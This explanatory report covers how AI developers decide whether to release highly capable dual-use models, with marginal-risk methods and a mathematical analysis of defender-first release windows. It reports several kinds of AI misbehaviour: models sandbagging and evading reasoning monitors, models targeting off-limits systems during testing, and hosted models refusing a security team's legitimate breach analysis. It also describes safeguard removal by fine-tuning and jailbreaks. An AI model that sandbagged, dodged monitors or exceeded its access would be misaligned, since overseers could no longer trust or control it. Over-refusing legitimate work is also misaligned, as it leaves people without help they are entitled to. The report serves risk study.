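# Releasing or withholding highly capable AI models: how the decision is made and what other technologies can teach

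## The choice between releasing and withholding a model

After training an AI model, a company has to decide who may use it, in what form and starting when. For most models this is an ordinary business decision. It becomes a matter of public safety when the model has an ability that few people had before and that is useful to both attackers and defenders.

Finding flaws in software is the clearest current case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in a working attack. OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers so they could fix them. A criminal who found the same flaws could have used them to break into other people's computers.

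Such an ability is usually called a dual-use capability, and biology has examples too. The AI developer Anthropic found that its strongest models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This helps people who design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. No developer can remove the harmful part of such an ability and keep the harmless part, so a large part of the decision is what form of access to offer.

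### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

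Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or a university might fine-tune one for a language that large companies neglect. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use or behaviour.

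Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's servers. For example, Anthropic launched its public model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When the classifiers detected a request about hacking or hazardous biology, an older, weaker model answered instead.

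Publishing a model's weights removes the protection of classifiers on the developer's servers, because anyone can run a private copy without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable and reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of published text models specifically to switch safeguards off.

A model's trained refusals remain when its weights are released, but they are fragile. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker need not collect the examples, because the model will write them on request. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to evidence that users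 can also weaken a model's safeguards accidentally while fine-tuning it for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change.

The most robust known defence is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may remove some useful ability. Filtering suits narrow bodies of knowledge, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. It is less clear what a developer would filter out to stop a good programming model from finding software flaws. Z.AI stated that the hacking ability of its model GLM-5.3 had grown faster than the company expected, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*.

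### Four forms of access

Developers can release a model to different degrees. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and laid out six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. More open releases let outsiders study and audit more but leave the developer with less control. Solaiman also found that large companies had moved towards closed releases in the years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

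The 2023 scheme sorts releases mostly by what the developer hands over. For dual-use models, who the user is and which safeguards apply to them now matter at least as much. Most current release decisions take one of four forms.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and automated systems | Everything, provided it keeps watch | Yes |
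| Trusted access | Vetted users, often with fewer safeguards | Requests, answers and who the users are | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Public hosted access | Anyone who meets the terms, with safeguards on | Requests and answers, often less about the user | Yes, by changing or stopping the service |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Almost nothing | No |

A model in internal use is already writing code and running experiments on the developer's own systems. This use is easy to overlook because the developer hasn't announced anything, and the developer itself sees only what its monitoring records.

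Trusted access lets a developer offer one model on two sets of terms. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The arrangement depends on choosing the right users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) warns that selecting users by field of expertise may shut out unforeseen contributions. Approved users can also share a login or a screen with unapproved people.

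A developer that offers public hosted access no longer chooses who uses the model, but it still controls how each request is handled. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable models to be retained for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI automatically monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. Such records raise privacy concerns for customers with sensitive data, and they show what a user typed, which may reveal little about the user's intent.

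The developer can also adjust hosted safeguards after launch. Fable 5's safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic acknowledged that they also caught harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November, early testing of Fable 5.2 had produced about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version. Anthropic says protection did not weaken. Hosted access is still not fully secure. In a brief first trial, testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a general method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. If a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, the fine-tuning can also override its safety training.

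Open weights are available to the most people in principle, but fewer can use them in practice than the word "open" suggests. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the hardware, the skills and a use for it. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in 2024. Running even a compressed version locally takes at least eight specialised chips at roughly $25,000 each. Renting computers lowers the upfront cost, and smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a laptop.

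The account by Tse and colleagues suggests that a model developer should take little comfort from the hardware barrier. Hardware costs limit how many people run the largest models at home, but they do little to keep the safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a model developer, and they stress that these groups interact. One professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then only have to download.

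### Why access is easier to widen than to narrow

A developer can move down the table one row at a time, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and broader access through Z.AI's own service followed. Z.AI presented the model on 14 August without its weights, explaining that it had become better at finding flaws than planned and needed further hardening. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Z.AI released the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues present this sequence as an example to follow, but Z.AI staff helped write their framework, and a two-week delay gives little evidence of whether the hardening survives fine-tuning.

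Until 28 August, Z.AI could have called off the release, but after that it could not undo it, because open weights, as Özcan and colleagues put it, "come with no undo button". Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it.

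The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can withdraw it, as Anthropic did that June. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, came to light, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both were back by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have suspended only the copies on servers it controlled or could influence.

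Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo all the effects of releasing it. Attackers still know about any security flaws they used it to find, and a competitor may have trained another model on its answers. Plans to widen access gradually can also fail. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

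The asymmetry gives a developer in doubt a reason to start with limited access, since waiting keeps both choices open (economists call this benefit option value). But waiting can also do harm that cannot be undone, for example if a hospital's systems fail in an attack that the model might have helped prevent.

### What withholding costs, and the dangers it leaves in place

How much people lose depends on what the developer withholds. Hosted access gives them most everyday uses of a model. With the weights, people can also run the model where no data may leave the building, study its inner workings, and repeat another laboratory's experiment on exactly the same version, which a hosted service cannot fully support. A developer that offers hosted access but keeps the weights private therefore imposes a much smaller loss than one that withholds the whole model.

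Withholding a model may hurt defenders most. When Anthropic released Fable 5, about 200 organisations in its programme for defenders had models of that class. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability in so few hands "barely moves the needle" for the industry. This is one executive's opinion, and it leaves out how repairs spread. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser, and each repair protects every user who installs the update. But those repairs don't fix software written for a single company. That company needs such a model itself, or somebody who will use one on its behalf.

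Withholding also concentrates power, because the developer keeps the model's benefits for its own work and decides which outsiders may share them. Solaiman treats this as the main tension in any release decision, since the controls that reduce misuse also leave a few rich companies in charge of the technology. Trusted access eases the problem for the people the developer admits but may make it worse for everyone else.

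An unreleased model is still dangerous because somebody may steal it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief could do whatever someone who downloads open weights can do, while defenders might have no comparable model. An employee with legitimate access could also misuse the model, and would already be past most of the barriers an outsider faces.

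A model may also do harm without any malicious user. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, and OpenAI paused some development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI later built a simulation around the incident. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual production safeguards, targeted off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The company now plans for unauthorised actions by a model during development as well as after release. Outsiders can see least during development, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities secure ways for authorities to learn of internal deployments that cross regulatory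 thresholds.

### Who decides

Solaiman wrote in 2023 that the organisations building AI systems largely determined how those systems were released, and they mostly still do. OpenAI judged Astra ready under its Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote for itself. A developer's executives usually make the decision on the advice of safety and security staff, and the board can overrule them. Özcan and colleagues note that one developer can, after little evaluation, freely publish what another considers too dangerous to open.

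Governments are increasingly involved in these decisions. US export controls took two models out of use within weeks of their launch, and Anthropic says it consults US officials as it widens access to Mythos. Officials who force a delay face the same uncertainty as the developer about what the model will do once other people use it.

Both sides look to earlier technologies for precedents, and each can find some. Those who favour caution can cite the physicists who stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission in 1940, while those who favour speed can cite the US export limits on strong encryption, which left ordinary products easier to break into.

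## Measuring what a model would add to harm and to defence

A model that can explain how a virus spreads adds little danger if the same explanation is already in textbooks. Release decisions should therefore consider marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The paper addresses models with public weights, but the same steps apply to any form of access.

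### Six steps, with software flaws as the example

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

The analyst first specifies who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. In this case the attackers range from lone hackers to state-backed groups, and they want to find flaws they can use to break in. Treating all cyberattacks as one threat would be too broad, because writing malicious software is a different task from finding flaws and needs its own analysis.

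The second step is to describe the risk that exists without the model. Attackers have long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until it fails. They also have an advantage over defenders, who have to guard against every usable flaw when an attacker needs only one.

Third, organisations already layer their defences so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker access to the whole system. They can run flaw-finding tools on their own code, and some pay outsiders who report bugs.

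The analyst asks what the model adds only at the fourth step. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Sellers on criminal marketplaces advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether they used open models. Hosted models were not clearly safer. A developer can monitor requests to a hosted model, but attackers and defenders may make the same requests.

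The fifth step is to ask how easily society can adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google used them to explain suspicious files in its malware-scanning service. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they can get more from automated analysis.

Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improvements in models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

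That last assumption now looks weak, because Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. Anyone repeating the analysis for Astra would answer the fourth step differently. They would also answer the second step differently, because attackers' existing tools now include other strong models.

The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let non-experts produce them easily and good defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, and only one covered all six steps.

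They said the method cannot settle a release decision by itself. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or consider what would be lost by withholding it, and it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### Four kinds of evidence

Capability tests are the cheapest way to find out what a model adds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes several, including a virology test with 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The tests are easy to repeat on the next model, but they don't capture the trial and error of a real attempt at misuse.

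In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 thought it multiplied a researcher's efforts but couldn't produce truly new insights. Zhang warns that such findings depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have.

Uplift trials measure marginal risk most directly, by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't. In a trial published in March 2026, novices did biosecurity knowledge tasks with several leading AI models or with internet search alone. The group with AI was about four times as accurate. Two earlier studies, cited by Kapoor and colleagues in 2024, had found that AI gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. The studies differ in design, so better models may explain only part of the change. Accurate answers are also far from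 enough to make a weapon, which takes materials and laboratory skill.

The fourth kind of evidence comes from testing a model with its safeguards removed, which shows what the model could do for someone who gets past them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, since either set alone can mislead. Its review of leading companies' disclosures found that the companies rarely tested both versions.

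This evidence is mostly about what an attacker gains. A model that scores highly at finding flaws also helps defenders, but to estimate how much, a developer would need to know how many of those flaws defenders would repair, and how quickly. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights can strengthen defenders, who can adapt a model and run it on their own systems. Whether this lowers the overall risk depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain access to better models. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

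### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of other open models had been reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests, but this is a poor measure of risk when anyone can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) instead assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, enough to retrain gpt-oss but not to build it from scratch.

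The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text.

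They compared the altered model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its High level in both fields.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

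The extra training made almost no difference to hacking ability. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The study probably exaggerates the advantage of gpt-oss over other open models, because the researchers did not retrain those models in the same way. It may also understate what a well-equipped attacker could do with gpt-oss, because the hacking exercises included no real, previously unknown flaws and the software tools were basic. Equal scores for gpt-oss and o3 would not mean equal risk, because OpenAI can monitor and withdraw o3 but not gpt-oss.

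How much a model would add to harm depends heavily on the attacker one imagines. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges would take 367 attempts. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network could not do so and stay unnoticed.

Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers and found unexplained phrases such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". The startup Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers do something similar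 when they register a trial's plan in advance, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results later.

Tse and colleagues consider worst-case fine-tuning necessary before any release of a leading model's weights. They would also set a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities than for a hosted model, since the developer can't step in after release. Their framework sorts models into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restrict access or widen it in stages) and a red zone (suspend the release). The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once altered and how much harm society can absorb. Under the framework, reviewers judge these factors together instead of testing each one separately, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

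### From evidence to a decision

Many large developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. These are levels of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

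A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

OpenAI's models moved quickly through the cybersecurity levels. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues placed every model they had evaluated well below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treated all three models in that family as High. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Although this finding was provisional, the company paused all activities involving Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*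 (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirmed the Critical rating when the model came out in September.

Acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense because it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help a state programme with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that current methods might soon be unable to give clear answers to such questions.

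In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. Only Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, and it was the first model OpenAI had released to do so.

OpenAI still released both models, but with stronger safeguards. It expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour, contained models in training more tightly, and offered the version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. It also began preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology.

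This kind of threshold measures ability, which is only one part of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that older safety-critical industries consider how likely and how severe a harm is, and distinguish the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them. A Critical rating requires OpenAI's staff to add safeguards but does not specify how much risk they may accept once those are in place.

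Whether to release a model remains a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviews can delay a model, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

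### Where the tests fall short

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. No later model can improve on a perfect score, and a model may also do well because the answers were in its training data. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's April knowledge cutoff. Astra again did better than Sol. But this kind of test soon goes out of date, because the next model's training data may include the same flaws.

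OpenAI's highest threshold is Critical, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same cybersecurity rating even if one is much more capable. Outside testers did not settle how much the two models differ in capability. The UK AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while results from the security company Irregular showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

More troublingly, models can recognise when someone is testing them. They may then behave better than they would in real use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task (sandbagging). OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so developers can't rely on that reasoning to tell whether a model is sandbagging.

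The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra were hard to reconcile. Scores on OpenAI's High-level tests fell slightly, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that Astra detected that it was being tested and underperformed. This is possible, but differences between the tests and testers could also explain the mixed results. In either case, a developer should treat a poor score as the minimum the model can do.

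When tests are inconclusive, staff have to rely on their own impressions. OpenAI based its August conclusion about Astra partly on expert assessments. For self-improvement it ran five tests, such as diagnosing failed research experiments and shortening the time needed to train a small language model. In thezvi's view, these tests don't give a full picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with a general sense of the model from internal use. Staff who work with a model every day notice things that tests miss, but outsiders can't reproduce their impressions, and these staff work for the company that wants to release the model.

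### A baseline that rises with each release

Every estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline, and developers use different ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the technology of an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups them into two types: a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and a world that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which type applies.

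The choice of baseline can determine the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice with 2023 technology has a 1% chance of carrying out a certain attack, and that each new model raises the chance by one percentage point. A developer that accepts any increase of up to two points over the best available model will approve every release. After ten releases the chance is 11%, and nobody has had to decide whether a ten-point increase was acceptable.

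Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. Wallace and colleagues raised the same concern about their own study, warning that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single large step. The essay *marginal risk is bs* makes the objection in moral terms, arguing that if a laboratory runs a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic, a second, equally careless laboratory does not excuse it.

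Defenders of the moving baseline reply that a fixed one attributes to a single model risk that would exist without it. If ten equally capable models are already free to download, withholding an eleventh protects hardly anyone and deprives people of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

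This is a good reply for a single release if the substitutes are as capable and as easy to get. It is much weaker when a company compares a new model with its own previous one, because the company raised the baseline itself. It also makes no one responsible for the total increase in risk. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, as Williams and colleagues note, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. A developer that accepts a small increase in risk with each release is applying a looser rule.

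A developer can report both comparisons, because comparing a model with the best one available shows what this release would change, while comparing it with the technology of a fixed year shows how much danger has built up. OpenAI already uses a fixed year in one of its thresholds. A model counts as High for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models regularly review whether the cumulative trend justifies a different threshold.

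### Who checks the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from the company that wants to release the model, but outsiders do some of the testing. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before release. It says OpenAI also planned to give outside testers guidance on examining the model's riskier abilities safely. Outside testers may reach a different conclusion from the developer, as the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

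How much auditors can check depends on their access. Tse and colleagues want auditors of open-weight models to have full access to the weights and internal states, since an attacker who downloads such a model can alter it directly.

People who read only the published results have less information. Zhang finds that evaluations are often opaque about their methods. Leaving out details may keep dangerous information from spreading, but it also makes it hard for others to check a test's quality or compare different developers' results.

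*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends requiring companies to disclose to approved government bodies what their models can do with and without safeguards. Officials could then check a company's safety claims without depending on what the company chose to publish.

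## Working out whom a delay would hold back

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get roughly the same capability from another model or method. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, buy hosted access through a front company or train a similar model itself. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software can do none of these things, so withholding the model from both may delay the volunteer longer than the agency.

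*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically. Its numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from data, so they cannot show which release policy is best. The equations are still useful because they separate questions that people often treat as one, such as how long attackers would wait for a capability and how much harm they would do with it.

### Three groups and four policies

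Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to seek out substitutes. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and use whatever is easy to get. Defenders range from corporate security teams to lone volunteers.

The developer chooses among four policies:

- Controlled access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers or behind vetting.
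- A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later.
- Safeguarded open weights, published at once with default safeguards.
- Minimally restricted open weights, published at once with few safeguards or none.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from any published weights. Default safeguards therefore stop only opportunistic attackers, and they also hinder some legitimate work.

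Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find substitutes at a constant rate, so the chance of finding one in the next week doesn't depend on how long the search has already lasted. At a rate of 2 a year, the average wait is six months.

Suppose that under restriction, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at rate s and defenders find them at rate d. Commey adds up how much time each group can expect to have the capability, discounting future time at rate r. The total is s / (r(s + r)) for attackers and d / (r(d + r)) for defenders. Restriction therefore gives the attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (s > d).

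Commey's baseline sets s at 0.95 and d at 0.70, so attackers get the capability after about 1.05 years on average and defenders after about 1.43, roughly four and a half months later.

One incident shows how a restriction can slow defenders down. After Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, its response team tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it usually takes to get round them.

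### When release gives attackers more

An access advantage for attackers is not enough to justify release, because release also gives the model to people who would otherwise have gone without it. Commey measures this effect as the capability that release has added to each group by a chosen date. For sophisticated attackers, the added capability after T years is q × e^(−sT), where q is the model's usefulness to them and e^(−sT) is the chance that they would still have lacked a substitute without the release. The same formula with d gives the added capability for defenders.

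If the baseline rates hold and the model is equally useful to sophisticated attackers and defenders, then after one year release has added 0.39 of the full capability to what the attackers would otherwise have, and 0.50 to what the defenders would. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for the model, so they gain nearly all of the capability from release, and withholding the model is effective against them.

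The comparison between sophisticated attackers and defenders can also go the other way. Commey gives two examples, both over one year:

- Defenders find substitutes quickly (d = 1.5) and attackers slowly (s = 0.2). Release adds 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders, about 3.7 times as much.
- Attackers find substitutes faster (s = 2, d = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to them. Release adds 0.68 to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders.

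The first example could describe a field in which large companies do most of the defending and can build good models themselves. The second could describe biology, if a model helped far more with making a pathogen than with making a vaccine.

Commey concludes that if a hostile state already has an equally good model, control is worthwhile only if the harm it stops other people from causing, including irreversible harm, outweighs the protection that defenders lose.

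### Whether a head start is long enough

A defender-first window is meant to avoid this problem by giving defenders the model before attackers have anything similar. For it to work, defenders have to use the model to find flaws, then write and install fixes, before attackers find a substitute or the model is released to the public.

Let m be the rate at which selected defenders finish this work, s the attackers' substitution rate as before, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes at around time u is m × e^(−mu) per unit of time. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to t gives the chance that the window works:

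P = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The fraction m/(m+s) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), attackers need three months (s = 4), and the window lasts one year. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the part in brackets is 0.989, so P is about 0.110. Withholding the model from the public forever would raise P only to 0.111.

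The baseline rates give a better result. Defenders need just under five months on average (m = 2.5), and attackers need a little over a year (s = 0.95). With a six-month window, the fraction is 0.725, the bracketed part is 0.822, and P is about 0.60.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average time to a substitute | Window | Chance that it works | Chance with no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
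| 24 months (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 12 months | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 6 months | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 6 months | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2.4 months (m = 5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 6 months | 0.55 | 0.56 |

When attackers are quick, faster repairs help much more than a longer window. In the last two rows, halving the time defenders need raises the chance from 0.37 to 0.55, while extending the window without limit adds about 0.01.

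The formula counts a defender as successful only if it installs its repairs before attackers get a substitute. This is a strict test, because a hospital that installs them a week later is still safer than one that never does. The formula is generous in other respects, since it leaves out faulty repairs and the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model. It also covers only the defenders whom the developer selected.

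### Which policy comes out best

Commey compared all four policies by valuing their benefits, harms and irreversible losses. In the baseline case, a window of 1.72 years ranked first, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because the calculation capped the window at two years and the result was close to that cap.

Commey then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wide access. Safeguarded open weights did best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

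Commey picked a range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges, without considering which were likely. A combination with severe misuse counts as much as one with hardly any, however likely each is in reality. These figures therefore don't mean there is a 43.6% probability that a developer should publish its weights.

Controlled access wins only 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges, but 32.3% with wider ones, where it is almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Many of its wins are also very small. In 118 of the 642, it beat the next policy by less than 0.01 units of welfare, compared with a typical margin of 0.227 across all combinations.

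In these results, the level of opportunistic misuse by unsophisticated attackers matters more than how quickly sophisticated attackers switch to substitutes. Controlled access wins 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. Its share changes much less with the speed of sophisticated attackers' substitution, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. People who argue that "the attackers will get it anyway" are usually thinking of sophisticated attackers, and so of the factor that matters less here.

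The assumed benefits of wide access also matter a great deal. Controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as they rise, so two people who agree completely about attackers could still disagree about release.

### What security researchers learned about publishing flaws

Computer security researchers had a version of this argument long before AI models could find flaws. A researcher who discovers a flaw can publish it, which warns users but also informs attackers, or keep quiet and hope that nobody else finds it. The usual compromise is to tell the software's maker privately and publish after a fixed period. Many researchers allow 90 days, a deadline that Google's Project Zero team made popular.

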